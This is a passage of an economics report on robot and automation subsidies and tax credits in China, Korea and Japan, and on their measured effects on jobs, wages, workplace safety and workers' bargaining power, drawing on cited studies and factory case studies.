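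The government, which took office in May 2017 after the previous president's impeachment, mainly wanted to make the tax system fairer and narrow the advantage of large companies, not to slow automation. The bill as a whole aimed to create jobs, redistribute income and raise revenue, according to People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (2017), a civic group that supported the bill's direction but thought it raised too little. The same reform also cut the credit for safety equipment by two percentage points, which is hard to explain as a measure against robots.

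When parliament considered the bill in November 2017, reviewers for its finance committee urged caution about the lower rates, arguing that the country urgently needed automated equipment to prepare for the "fourth industrial revolution". In the passages that Han and Lee quote, the reviewers do not discuss whether the machines would replace workers.

### What the smaller credit did

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, used the reform as a natural experiment, because it raised the cost of automation for larger firms but not for small ones. They found that robot installations fell in industries where the reform affected a large share of firms. A later version of the study, in Braun's thesis, also compares Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, relative to which Korean installations fell by 28 percent after the reform.

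That is a large response to a price increase of about 2 percent, since a large firm paid 99 percent of a robot's price instead of 97. If Korean firms responded as strongly as the Chinese firms that Cheng, Drozd and colleagues studied, they would eventually use about 8 percent less automation equipment per worker. New purchases can temporarily fall by more. If firms normally buy 12 new robots a year for every 100 in use, reducing the total by 8 over three years means buying about 22 percent fewer robots in that period. So a fall of 28 percent is possible, but it would require almost all buyers to be larger firms and the whole adjustment to happen quickly.

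Some of the fall probably had other causes. The government also reduced research credits for large firms, and companies may have expected further measures against them. Robot purchases also depend heavily on when electronics and car makers build new plants, and that timing can differ between Korea and Japan. Comparing Korean industries with each other avoids some of these problems, but industries dominated by large firms may already have been slowing.

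The company data contain no figures on robots, so the researchers looked at all investment in fixed assets. Affected firms reduced this investment, relative to firms that kept the full credit, by an amount equal to about 3 percent of their total assets. This drop also suggests that the other reforms contributed, because losing 2 percent of the price of one kind of equipment could hardly have caused it alone.

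Tax figures do not settle whether automation collapsed. Han and Lee reproduce a parliamentary budget forecast in which the credit's cost falls 75 percent, from 387 billion won in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019. Even if only large firms had used the credit, the lower rate would have reduced the cost by just 67 percent, so the forecasters must have expected firms to invest less or to claim less for other reasons. But in the tax data that Braun cites, the credit for manufacturers totaled roughly $430 million in 2019, or about 500 billion won, though the two figures may not count the same things.

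Braun finds that firms with easy access to finance moved money from automation to other uses, and their sales and profits later improved. The researchers conclude that the old credit had led these firms to buy robots that were not worth having. Firms short of finance invested less and saw no such improvement. This fits Ma's model of China, in which a uniform subsidy most helps firms that can already borrow cheaply. The later version of the study finds no clear average effect on employment.

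### From the robot credit to AI

Korea had been moving away from investment incentives, but in April 2023 it brought back a temporary investment tax credit for the first time in 12 years and raised the rates for strategic technologies such as semiconductors, according to Asia Business Daily's *More Tax Benefits for Actual Investments This Year*. The temporary credit gave firms a reason to bring purchases forward to that year.

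In 2025 Korea added AI to its list of national strategic technologies. A later draft rule from the finance ministry would make data centers eligible for the credit for those technologies if their main purpose is to provide AI services. Another proposed rule would let small firms with smart factories write off equipment over as little as half its standard life. On Braun's assumptions, shortening the write-off period from ten years to five is worth about 2.4 percent of the equipment's price, slightly more than the two percentage points that larger firms lost in the 2017 reform.

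The debate over a real robot tax has returned. In 2024 Lee Jae Myung, then the opposition leader and now president, proposed a charge on AI and robots to support people who lose their jobs. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a *Korea Times* opinion piece by Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, opposes the idea because Korea's working-age population is shrinking. Atkinson and Kim would raise the investment credit to 10 percent for firms of every size and reward companies that adopt AI without reducing employment. The 2017 reform offers some evidence against raising the credit for all firms, since large firms with easy access to finance seem to have done better after their credit fell.

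### How the designs compare with China's

| | Guangdong's campaign | Japan's labor-saving subsidy | Korea's automation credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Labor shortage and cost, then upgrading | Labor shortage and the need for higher pay | Productivity and competitiveness |
| Firms favored | Mostly larger industrial firms | Small and medium firms | Small firms get the highest rate, but large ones claim more often |
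| Conditions on wages or jobs | Few beyond a forecast of staffing | Better terms for wage increases, no protection of headcount | None |
| Is replacing workers a target? | Yes | Saving work is a target, cutting staff is not | No |

The figures in the last row differ partly because Japan and Dongguan measured different things. Japan's general type requires each applicant to calculate a labor-saving index, the share of working hours on a task that a machine saves. If the furniture maker's robot takes over 80 hours of work a week and needs 16 hours of tending, its index is 0.8. Dongguan would have reported the same robot as a reduction in posts. In either place, the number of jobs lost depends on whether the firm already had vacancies. Vacancies were more likely in Japan, which at first required applicants to prove a labor shortage, than in Dongguan, which had no such rule.

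Korea attached a job condition to its general investment credit, but not to its automation credit. From 2018, medium-sized firms that reduced their staff could not claim the general credit, according to an official evaluation that Han and Lee quote. But that credit gave medium-sized firms only 1 or 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for the automation credit, and a firm could claim only one investment credit for the same machine. A firm that wanted to replace workers with robots would have chosen the automation credit anyway.

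Chinese cities could easily have copied parts of the Japanese design. Dongguan already collected staffing forecasts, so it could have asked for evidence of unfilled jobs on the same form. Making firms repay subsidies when wages failed to rise would have been harder, because the city would have had to check payrolls for years after paying. Officials would also have lost some of the applicants who helped them meet their targets.

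## What happened to jobs, wages and hours

By early 2017, after about two and a half years of subsidies, Dongguan credited its program with replacing about 200,000 workers. The city's data, which Huang cites, cover 2,698 projects, an average of about 74 workers per project. A year earlier the city had expected 71,000 jobs to disappear. But few firms seem to have laid anyone off. In March 2016 vice mayor He Yu said a survey of manufacturers that had automated found that only about 20 percent had laid off workers, and that some of the others had hired. The vice mayor told China Daily that laid-off workers could easily find new jobs because job seekers in Dongguan had an average of 1.2 offers each.

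### Lost posts and dismissals

Both figures can be right, because a job can disappear without a dismissal. In a hypothetical factory with 1,000 workers, 3 percent quit every month, so the factory has to hire 30 people a month to stay the same size. If a new machine does the work of 74 people, the manager can stop hiring for about two and a half months and move workers from the old line into the jobs of those who quit. The city records 74 replaced workers, and the firm truthfully tells a survey that it laid nobody off.

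The loss falls on the 74 people the factory would otherwise have hired. They never appear in its records, so nobody counts them. They soon find other work if nearby factories are short of workers, but may not if the whole district stops hiring at the same time.

Huang gives two further reasons why Dongguan saw no mass dismissals. Firms usually replaced equipment gradually, which gave them time to reassign workers, and a few expanded enough to keep everyone. A firm's ability to expand depended on its place in its industry. Carmakers, which take most of the profit in their supply chain, could raise output more easily than their parts suppliers, but even jobs at carmakers became less secure when growth in the car market slumped from 2017.

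Neither of Dongguan's figures is reliable. The 200,000 is probably a sum of applicants' forecasts, as the 71,000 was. The survey counted firms instead of workers, and China Daily does not report how many answered. If a fifth of the 2,698 projects led to layoffs, and each of those eliminated the average 74 posts, about 40,000 people were laid off. The number would be higher if the layoffs were mostly at the largest plants. The survey would also have missed workers who resigned because their employer had cut their overtime.

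Huang also cites a study of 299 Guangdong manufacturers that had upgraded their technology. They cut an average of 96 workers each, or 9.58 percent of their staff. These figures imply that the firms averaged about 1,000 workers. The median manufacturer in the Guangdong and Hubei survey had 160, so the result may not apply to smaller firms. Cuts on individual production lines were much deeper. In the four Dongguan factories where Huang measured the cuts, automated lines lost between 67 and 85 percent of their workers. If cuts of that size were typical, the automated lines in the 299 firms had employed only about one in eight of the firms' workers.

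Other official counts were larger still. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) repeats a figure of two million workers replaced by robots in Zhejiang between 2013 and 2015. At the 15 workers per robot estimated by Freeman's team, replacing them would have taken about 133,000 robots, more than all of China had in 2013, so the figure must include a lot of other machinery.

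### How economists estimate a city's robots

To find out what automation did to employment, economists have to compare places that got more robots with places that got fewer. Because no city-level figures on robot use are published in China, they calculate robot exposure, an estimate of how many robots per thousand workers a city faces, given its industries. Giuntella, Lu and Wang took the method from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on the United States. For each industry they multiply two numbers, then add up the results:

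(the industry's share of the city's workers in 2000) × (robots in that industry nationwide ÷ thousands of workers in that industry nationwide in 2000)

Suppose there are only two industries. Electronics has 10 robots per thousand workers nationwide and furniture has 1. City A has 40 percent of its workers in electronics and 60 percent in furniture, so its exposure to robots is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1, or 4.6. City B has 10 percent in electronics and 90 percent in furniture, so its exposure is 1.9. If the number of robots in electronics doubles nationwide, City A's exposure rises by 4 and City B's by 1. Economists can check whether workers in City A did worse than workers in City B over the same years.

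The employment shares come from 2000, before robots had spread in China, so later job losses cannot affect them. But the method doesn't count the robots actually installed in either city. If City B paid half the price of every robot and its furniture makers bought three times as many as furniture makers elsewhere, its estimated exposure would hardly change.

Another difficulty is that an industry may buy robots because its orders are booming or because it can't find workers, and either would affect jobs directly. Giuntella and his co-authors therefore used the average number of robots per worker in the same industries in nine European countries as an instrument. This isolates the part of China's robot growth that European growth predicts, which they assume reflects robots getting better and cheaper everywhere. The approach would fail if something else, such as a fall in world demand for electronics,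 had affected the same industries in both China and Europe.

### Jobs, pay and hours in China

The study follows 7,098 people from the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey run by Peking University. All were between 16 and 59 in 2010 and worked for wages outside farming. Interviewers surveyed them again in 2012, 2014 and 2016. The researchers compared each person across years, so differences between people in schooling or talent cannot explain the results.

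A rise in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely exposure varied across cities and years) lowered a person's chance of having a job by an estimated 5.4 percentage points, or about 7 percent. Most of those who lost work kept looking for it. Unemployment rose by 4.3 points, while the share of people who had stopped looking rose by about 1 point, an estimate that could be due to chance.

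People who kept their jobs earned 7.8 percent less per hour and worked 8 percent more hours, or about 18 more a month than their previous average of 220. Their yearly earnings did not clearly change. The researchers suggest that workers who expect a lasting cut in hourly pay work longer to protect their income, especially when unemployment is a threat. That is plausible in places like Dongguan, where overtime already supplied most of the monthly wage.

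The results for pay and hours are less reliable than those for jobs. Because of a technical problem, the 2016 survey did not collect the incomes of people who had stayed in the same job since 2014, so the pay and hours figures stop in 2014 and cover only 3,874 people. In this smaller sample, the European figures also predict robot adoption in China much less accurately. Workers reported their own hours and pay, which adds errors.

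The effects differed by age:

| Age in 2010 | Had a job | Took technical training in the past year | Retired early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | −3.7 points | +4.2 points | No change |
| 25–44 | −4.1 points | +1.4 points | No change |
| 45–59 | −6.9 points | No change | +0.4 points |

The effects varied as much by education as by age. Employment fell by about 9 percent among people with a middle school education or less and by 3.5 percent among high school graduates. Employment did not clearly change among people with at least three years of college. Men lost more jobs and more hourly pay than women, while women's hours rose more.

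Young workers responded to robots mainly by training. The share taking a technical course in a given year more than doubled, rising 4.2 points from its usual 3.4 percent. The courses included languages, accounting and driving, which suggests that some workers were preparing to leave the factory. Robots had no effect on attendance at political education classes, which teach no job skills, so the rise in training was not part of a general increase in classes. Early retirement rose by half, but from 0.4 percent of the sample, so it accounts for only about one in 27 of the lost jobs.

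The estimated job losses are probably too large for robots alone to have caused them. The study does not report how many robots one standard deviation represents, but *Robots as Guardians*, a later study of Chinese cities by Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), implies about 0.4 robots per thousand workers. If the figure was similar here, each robot would have eliminated between several dozen and more than a hundred jobs, compared with the 15 that Freeman's team estimated.

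Giuntella and his co-authors tested the obvious alternative explanations by controlling for each city's trade and foreign investment, leaving out electronics and then cars, and recalculating exposure from the industries each city had in 1982. The results hardly changed. A more likely explanation is that firms buying robots also bought other labor-saving machines, whose effects the method attributes to robots. If so, the study overstates the effect of each robot but may estimate a campaign's effect fairly well, since Chinese cities subsidized many kinds of machine.

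Huang cites research showing that raises lagged far behind productivity in some firms that adopted robots, and that pay stagnated or fell in others. Officials in Dongguan said that subsidized firms had raised productivity by 65 percent on average.

### Informal work

Some displaced workers moved into informal jobs, which usually come without a contract or social insurance. Lin's *Robots and Informal Employment in China* used household data from 2010 to 2018 and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised the share of informal employment by 1.16 percentage points. The increase came from people moving from formal jobs to informal ones, mostly outside manufacturing or in less routine work. New workers and people returning to work did not drive it.

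A rise of 1.16 points is about 12 workers in every thousand. With one robot per thousand workers, that is close to Freeman's 15 jobs per robot, although the two studies measure different things. It is also far below the losses the household study implies.

Lin also found that wives were more likely to start working, and to take informal jobs, if their husbands had informal rather than formal jobs. The same was true of daughters and their mothers. A family can therefore have more people at work after robots arrive and still be less secure, even though employment figures would show a gain.

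### Safer factories

Automation also removed some of the most dangerous work. Between 2013 and 2019, as China's stock of robots grew from about 127,000 to 757,000, serious workplace accidents fell from 0.218 to 0.040 per thousand people, and deaths fell by about half. Luo and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers prevented about 0.25 accidents and 0.035 deaths per thousand people each year. They attribute roughly two-thirds of the fall in accidents and more than 70 percent of the fall in deaths to robots.

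Chinese officials have reasons to underreport accidents, so the researchers also used a household health survey that asked people about recent injuries and work-related illness. They also looked at the number of searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for how to certify a workplace injury or claim compensation. Both measures also improved where robot exposure was higher.

The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. In the abstract of the journal version, Luo and colleagues report that one standard deviation more exposure cut accidents by 0.100 per thousand people, when the average was 0.122. It would be surprising if so few robots had prevented four-fifths of serious accidents, and as with jobs, other new machinery may explain part of the drop.

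Luo and colleagues find that almost all of the fall in accidents came from the same occupations becoming safer. A 7 percent fall in employment is far too small to explain a four-fifths drop in accidents. Older and less educated workers and those in physically demanding factory jobs benefited most. Older and less educated workers also lost the most jobs in the household study, though the people who lost jobs were not necessarily the ones whose work became safer.

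*Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) finds evidence that robots affect the health of Chinese manufacturing workers in two opposing ways. One reason robots may do harm is that workers worry about job security.

### Japan

In Japan, robots seem to have added jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses Japan Robot Association records that go back to 1978. The records give the number of robots sold and their total price for each industry and type of work, which makes it possible to calculate what a welding or assembly robot cost in a given year.

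Makers of cars and other transport equipment rely on welding robots, whose price fell steeply, while electronics firms mostly use assembly robots, whose price fell less. The researchers could therefore compare industries whose robots became much cheaper with industries whose robots did not. When an industry's robots became 1 percent cheaper, it used 1.54 percent more of them and employed 0.44 percent more people.

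Heavy buying by an industry might itself change the price. To address this, the researchers recalculated prices without each industry's own purchases, used export prices instead, and dropped the car and electrical machinery industries, which buy the most robots. Their results held each time.

The researchers attribute the extra jobs to the productivity effect, as firms whose costs fell cut their prices and sold more. Cheaper robots alone would not have been enough, because robots are a small part of total costs. If they make up 2 percent of a firm's costs, a 10 percent fall in their price cuts total costs by only 0.2 percent. In their model, falling robot prices are a sign of technical progress that also lets robots do new tasks, and most of the savings come from those tasks.

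This makes the Japanese result a poor guide to the effects of subsidies, even though a subsidy also makes robots cheaper. A factory that gets 15 percent off still buys the same robot, so its savings and any growth in its sales will be smaller than if robots had improved.

Adachi and his colleagues also compared local areas and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 percent, with nearly all the gain in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's matching estimate for the United States was a fall of 1.6 percent. In an article for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Adachi and his colleagues describe Japan's experience as peculiar because it adopted robots very early and made them at home. Making robots also creates jobs, which a country that imports its robots does not get.

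### A direct test of subsidies: Japanese nursing homes

Few studies examine jobs at workplaces that adopted robots because of subsidies. The clearest one covers nursing homes in Japan, where prefectures began subsidizing care robots in 2015. The subsidies usually covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) matches each prefecture's plans for 2017 with a survey of 857 homes. The planned number of robots ranged from zero to more than one per home and averaged 0.21.

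Prefectures with and without subsidies faced similar ageing and similar shortages of care workers, and by 2019 all but four of the 47 offered subsidies. The differences in subsidies in 2017 were therefore mostly differences in timing, which allowed the researchers to use them as an instrumental variable.

One more planned robot per home raised the share of homes with robots by 43 percentage points. At the average number of planned robots per home, that effect is about 9 percentage points. Since 26 percent of homes had robots, subsidies may explain about a third of the adopters. In the 2016 survey of Chinese manufacturers, subsidies could explain at most 15 percent of adopters.

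Care homes that adopted robots because of the subsidies had about 26 percent more staff. All of the increase was in non-regular workers, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12, while the number of regular staff did not clearly change. Homes with robots were also less likely to report difficulty keeping staff.

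An increase of 26 percent is hard to believe, because the average home had 80 employees and would have had to hire about 20 more after buying devices such as bed sensors and wearable lifting aids. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots shows a gap of only about 6 percent. Eggleston and colleagues note that homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple comparison understate the effect. But the 26 percent estimate may also include some of the effect of other improvements in care, because prefectures paid for these from the same fund as the robot subsidies, and the researchers could control for some of them only by whether a prefecture offered them.

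Homes could not have paid for many more hours of work, because they were already almost full, the government sets their fees, and adopting robots did not raise their revenue. They most likely spread similar hours over more part-time staff, but the survey did not ask about hours, so the researchers could not check. In an earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which would fit shorter hours or less night work.

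A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), followed homes over several years. The results again showed that homes that adopted robots had more staff and kept them longer, especially non-regular care workers. The study did not use the subsidies as an instrument, so this may be because growing homes were more likely to buy robots.

### Korea's subsidized smart factories

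Firms that receive subsidies can differ greatly from those that don't, so judging subsidies by what happens to the recipients can be misleading. In 2019 Bang Hyung-jun of the Korea Labor Institute studied small and medium-sized Korean machinery makers that had received smart-factory subsidies of up to 50 million won per firm between 2014 and 2017. Participating firms averaged 83 workers in 2017, compared with about 5 at other firms.

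A standard comparison suggested that the program had added 20 to 25 workers per firm. But the firms that joined had already been growing faster than the others. Once Bang controlled for that earlier growth, the estimated gain shrank to between 0 and 6 workers and could have been due to chance. Bang also ran the standard methods on invented data in which the program had no effect, and the results still showed job gains.

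Bang's survey also suggests that small firms rarely built such systems without help. None of the 650 respondents outside the program reported having a smart factory, though some may have had similar software without calling it that, since the term is closely tied to the program. Only about one project in eleven involved robots or connected devices, so the result is little evidence about robot arms.

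The Korea Federation of SMEs, a small-business association, reported better results for a similar scheme. Half of the subsidized firms had added jobs, about two each, according to *One Year After Introducing the 'Win-Win Smart Factory'*, but the news report mentions no comparison with other firms. The federation later compared 302 subsidized firms with 304 firms of similar sales in the same industries and again found more jobs, according to Asia Economy's *SMEs Increase Sales, Employment, and Innovation Activities After Adopting Smart Factories*. Matching firms by size may not be enough, because Bang's findings show that two firms with the same sales can be growing at very different rates.

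Who does the work can also change even when total employment does not. Lee and Kim (2024), using the Korea Labor Institute's survey of workplaces, found that smart factories reduced the workload of production workers, especially where they made the same product repeatedly, and increased the workload of managers and technical staff.

Research suggests that Korean firms and industries that use robots have fewer jobs as a result. A study of 8,771 firms, published in the Bank of Korea's journal, found that employment grew about 2 percent less in firms with robots than in firms without them, according to Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. Among firms with at least 300 employees, the gap was 4.2 percent. Firms that adopted AI had faster job growth than the average firm but slower growth in real wages. The AI figures end in 2021, before chatbots spread through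 offices, so they may not hold for today's systems.

Hyejin Kim (2024), in *The impact of robots on labor demand*, studied job vacancies in Korean cities. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the growth rate of vacancies by 2.6 percentage points in manufacturing and by 2.5 points in routine jobs, but vacancies as a whole did not fall.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some compare firms and others compare places. Suppose two rival factories each have 100 workers. One buys robots, lowers its prices and grows to 105, while the other loses orders and shrinks to 90. A comparison of the two shows that the factory with robots ended up with 15 more workers, although together they lost 5 jobs. Ma's employment result, which covers only large firms, has the same weakness. A study of whole cities counts both factories if they are in the same city, but misses the loss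 if the rival is elsewhere.

Market growth also matters. A firm that can sell more will keep its workers and produce more, while a firm with flat sales needs fewer people. Japan's data begin in 1978, when its carmakers and electronics firms were expanding abroad. The Chinese household study covers 2010 to 2016, when annual growth in China's manufacturing exports fell from 30 percent to minus 7 percent.

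Robots may even have protected jobs during that slump. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Hong Ma, Chan Yu and Fan Zhang (2025) used customs records of robot imports to measure how many robots each Chinese prefecture had at the start of the slowdown. Where exports fell, prefectures with more robots lost fewer jobs, because their firms sold more at home. The difference in employment between prefectures at the 75th and 25th percentiles for robots was small, about 0.16 percentage points. College-educated managers gained the most.

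This result is compatible with the job losses in the household study, which measures what happened to workers as exposure rose. The export study measures whether robots softened a particular shock. A factory with robots may survive a bad year that closes its competitor and still employ fewer people than it did before it automated.

Studies also differ in which workers they cover. The household study covers people who already had wage jobs in 2010, so it can show that a 50-year-old machine operator lost work, but it leaves out a 19-year-old who arrived in Dongguan in 2015 and found that the factories had stopped hiring. Vacancy data like Kim's come closer to measuring what happened to newcomers. Dongguan's own figures suggest that much of the job loss there affected newcomers, since most firms cut positions without layoffs.

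### Subsidized robots may do more harm to jobs

Except for the studies of Japanese nursing homes and Korean smart factories, this research measures the effect of robots regardless of who paid for them. The European instrument is designed to exclude robot purchases that were particular to China, including those that subsidies caused, so the job losses estimated with it cannot be attributed to the campaigns.

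The robots that a subsidy adds may well be worse for employment than the average robot, because many of them are "so-so" automation. With the 15 percent subsidy, the furniture maker saves 5,000 yuan a year for each post its robot replaces, while its competitor saves 10,000 yuan per post without any subsidy. The smaller saving gives the furniture maker less room to lower its prices, sell more and hire.

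A machine subsidy in Dongguan probably did less harm in 2014, when factories had jobs they could not fill, than it would during a slump.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing jobs at Chinese firms that received subsidies with jobs at similar firms that did not. Dongguan has some of the records such a study would need, including the staffing forecast in each firm's application and each project's completion date. Researchers would still need the firms' actual payrolls from before and after the subsidy.

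## How machines change workers' bargaining power

A machine can lower a worker's pay even if the firm never buys it. When an employer would have trouble doing without its workers, they can bargain for wages above what other employers would offer. A cheaper machine weakens this bargaining power by giving the employer an alternative.

### The wage formula

Economists often describe a wage bargain with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash:

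wage = b + β × (c − b)

The worker's outside option, b, is the monthly pay of the best job available elsewhere. The employer's fallback cost, c, is what the firm would spend each month to get the same work done without that worker, including finding and training a replacement. Any wage between b and c suits both sides. The worker's share of the gap is β, which is higher if, for example, a union can stop production.

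Suppose, with invented figures, that a welder could earn 3,500 yuan a month elsewhere and that the firm's fallback cost is 12,000 because experienced welders are hard to find. The gap is 8,500 yuan. If β is 0.4, the welder gets 3,400 of it, and the wage is 6,900 yuan. If a robot can then do the work for 5,000 yuan a month, the gap shrinks to 1,500 yuan, the welder's share to 600, and the wage to 4,100.

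If a subsidy then cuts the robot's cost by 15 percent, to 4,250 yuan, the wage drops to 3,800. With running costs like those in the furniture example, a cut of that size would take a subsidy of about 19 percent of the purchase price. The firm still doesn't buy the robot, because the welder is cheaper. The city pays nothing and records no project, but the welder earns 300 yuan less a month.

A robot that costs more than 12,000 yuan a month has no effect on the wage, because the firm already has a cheaper alternative. If the robot costs less than 3,500 yuan, no wage suits both the firm and the welder, so the firm replaces the welder. Between those two figures, the robot's cost is a ceiling on the wage. Employers seldom cut existing workers' pay suddenly, so the threat of replacement is more likely to lead to smaller raises or lower pay for new recruits. Nobody appears to have measured how much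 Chinese subsidies lowered pay at firms that did not automate, since the available evidence comes mostly from factories that did.

### Two disputes over new machines

In the Dongguan and Guangzhou factories that Huang describes, veteran workers acted together over new machines only twice. One dispute was at the Dongguan furniture company whose workers had no union. The company made doors, and after the financial crisis hurt the property market, its owner switched to expensive fire-resistant ones that contained asbestos, which causes cancer. In 2011 the owner bought a semi-automatic press that applied the glue and pressed the layers together.

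The veterans in the pressing unit were paid by the piece and had been earning about 6,000 yuan a month. In the press's first month they earned more than 8,000, because they made more doors. The owner soon began hiring younger workers at 3,000 yuan. The head of the unit called a strike and persuaded the new recruits to join. Production stopped for about two hours, until the owner told the strikers that anyone who wanted to quit could collect their wages that day. The veterans were in their forties, and most feared that they would not find other work, so they went back. The owner fined each striker 100 yuan, then automated painting and cutting as well.

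*From 'Labour Dividend' to 'Robot Dividend'* (Huang and Sharif, 2017) reports that the veterans' skilled colleagues also lost pay. Jun, a carpenter at the factory, explained that each unit's head recruited from their own hometown, so the pressers came mostly from Hunan and the painters from Henan, and the other units did not join the strike. He thought the owner would have had to give in if they had. The formula supports this view, because an owner who can replace one unit with recruits at 3,000 yuan has a low fallback cost, but replacing every unit at once would mean losing weeks of production.

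A car-seat plant in Guangzhou had Japanese investors and a union that bargained over wages every year. A welder there with ten years' service earned twice as much as a novice. As welders' wages rose, the plant began to bring in welding robots in 2011 and 2012. Management then asked the welders to become ordinary operators and give up a skill allowance of 350 yuan a month. They would have lost more than 350 yuan, because the allowance also counted toward overtime pay and other benefits.

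The plant needed workers' consent for important changes, and many welders refused to sign. After more than a year of negotiation, the welders who had become operators kept 120 yuan, about a third of the allowance. Those who still welded the parts that robots could not reach kept 250 to 300 yuan. According to a separate field study of what appears to be the same plant, welders on one line stopped work and the company dismissed everyone on that line. The union's slow negotiation seems to have achieved more than the stoppage.

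The workers did not regard the result as a victory. The plant's workforce had shrunk from 1,000 to 700 in a few years, and most new recruits were agency workers, temporary workers or student interns. The firm offered senior workers a month's pay for each year of service, plus one more month, if they would resign. Most refused, because their open-ended contracts entitled them to two months' pay per year of service if the firm dismissed them. A worker with eight years' service would have received nine months' pay for resigning but sixteen if dismissed. In the formula, that entitlement adds to the employer's fallback cost, so a secure contract strengthens a worker's position even when a robot can do the work.

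Both firms bought their machines before Dongguan started its subsidy in 2014, so the disputes show how machines affect bargaining, but not whether subsidies have any further effect. In *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the World"* (2019), Sharif and Huang found that subsidies played only a minor role in the automation plans of the Dongguan firms they studied.

### Resigning without severance pay

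Most firms avoided open disputes by letting workers leave on their own. Chinese law requires employers to pay laid-off workers a month's wages for each year of service, but employees who resign usually get nothing, so withholding overtime, as some Dongguan employers did, was cheaper than a layoff. According to Huang and Sharif, the average manufacturing wage in Dongguan was 4,062 yuan a month, while the minimum wage was 1,510.

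A worker with three years' service on that average wage would be owed about 12,200 yuan in severance if dismissed. If the factory instead cuts all overtime and pays only the minimum wage, staying costs the worker about 2,550 yuan a month compared with a similar job elsewhere. After five months the worker has lost more than the severance was worth, and the firm may still not have dismissed anyone. Leaving at once makes sense, especially if other factories are hiring. Being able to find a similar job elsewhere therefore protects the worker's income but also saves the employer the cost of a layoff.

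Some employers could shrink their workforce through ordinary turnover, without cutting overtime. At a bicycle-helmet factory in Dongguan, the injection-moulding department went from 240 workers to 120 after it automated. The manager told Huang and Sharif that the company had not asked anyone to quit, and compared the process to natural selection. Before 2014 the factory had to replace its whole workforce one and a half times a year. At that rate, a department that stopped hiring would lose half its workers in about five months.

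### Why skilled craftspeople went first

A machine that costs 5,000 yuan a month is no threat to someone who earns 4,000, but it can replace someone who earns 7,000. In 2015, when the average wage in Dongguan was 3,489 yuan, veteran carpenters there earned 6,000 to 8,000 yuan a month and skilled helmet cutters about 5,000. Huang found that these craftspeople were often the main target for replacement, because of both their wages and their bargaining power. Similarly, robots in Guangdong's appliance industry replaced experienced metal polishers, who were among its best-paid workers, according to Luethje, Li and Bormann, in *Who earns the gains from automation?*

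At the helmet factory, a new worker needed six months to learn to cut ventilation holes by hand but only three days to learn to run the robot that cut them. Hand cutters made 15 pieces an hour and earned 5,000 yuan a month, while robot operators made 40 pieces an hour and earned 4,000. If both work the same hours, the robot cuts the labor cost of each helmet by 70 percent, not counting the cost of the robot. The factory is also less vulnerable to resignations, because a replacement can start within the week. The factory still cut some helmets by hand and moved its own cutters to the robots, partly because the noise and dust put younger workers off.

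Robots also made it much harder for workers to press a grievance by quietly slowing down, as they can on a hand line, because the robot sets the pace. Several factories switched from piece rates to hourly pay because output now depended on the speed of the machine. A worker at an electronics factory told Huang that people used to control the machine and work at their own pace, but now the machine controlled them.

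However, automation can strengthen some workers' bargaining power. Huang and Sharif cite a 2015 study of Chinese car plants by the sociologist Lu Zhang, who found that plants with few spare parts in stock and closely linked machines are easy to disrupt. A small group can halt the whole plant by stopping one station. Only the workers who remain have this power, and it benefits most those the firm cannot easily replace, such as maintenance technicians.

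### Who feared automation

Workers in southern China mostly welcomed the machines. Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, surveyed more than 2,400 production workers and 600 companies in 19 cities in Guangdong just before the pandemic. Among workers who had experienced automation, 63 percent said it had made their work less strenuous and 54 percent less dangerous. Pay had risen for 28 percent of those who had seen automation in their unit and fallen for 7 percent. Only 2 percent of all workers surveyed had lost their job or had to change positions because of new technology in the previous two years. Nearly half thought that machines could do their job within a decade.

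Wu and Sun asked workers how worried they would be about losing their jobs if their firm automated. Workers with local household registration were more worried than migrants, although the law protects locals better. Locals can send their children to public schools and qualify for housing subsidies, so losing a job can also mean losing a settled life. Many migrants had land in their home village, had already moved once for work, and mentioned delivery, ride-hailing and insurance sales as other jobs they could take.

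Local workers also cost their employers more. In Shenzhen, an employer had to pay 6 percent of a local worker's salary for medical insurance but could choose a plan costing 0.5 percent or less for a migrant. On a monthly salary of 5,000 yuan, that is 300 yuan for a local and at most 25 for a migrant, which gives a firm more reason to automate the local worker's job.

A worker replaced by a machine loses the difference between their wage and what their next-best job would pay. A hypothetical welder who earns 6,900 yuan a month and could get 3,500 elsewhere would lose 3,400, while a migrant who earns 3,800 and could also get 3,500 elsewhere would lose only 300. The migrant has less to fear from a robot because the job paid little more than the alternatives, so a lack of fear does not mean that workers are in a strong bargaining position.

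Wu and Sun estimate that about 30 percent of the difference in worry between locals and migrants came from how easy workers thought it would be to find a similar job. The difference was modest, about as large as the effect of one more level of education. Long-serving workers worried less, even though they thought they had fewer alternatives.

The survey has two important weaknesses. Local government offices distributed it, so some workers may have answered cautiously. It also reached only current factory workers, so it left out anyone who had lost a factory job to a machine and had not found another. Wu and Sun consider that bias small, because firms were desperate for workers at the time.

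### Wage bargaining at car suppliers

Car-parts workers in Guangdong had unusually strong unions, but these unions did not bargain over machines. Yang and Luo (2021), in *¿Las máquinas sustituyen a los humanos?*, studied eight suppliers to Japanese car brands in 2017. All eight had strikes in 2010 and later set up elected unions and regular wage bargaining. Average pay rose by more than 10 percent a year, to about 5,460 yuan a month, almost three times the local minimum wage.

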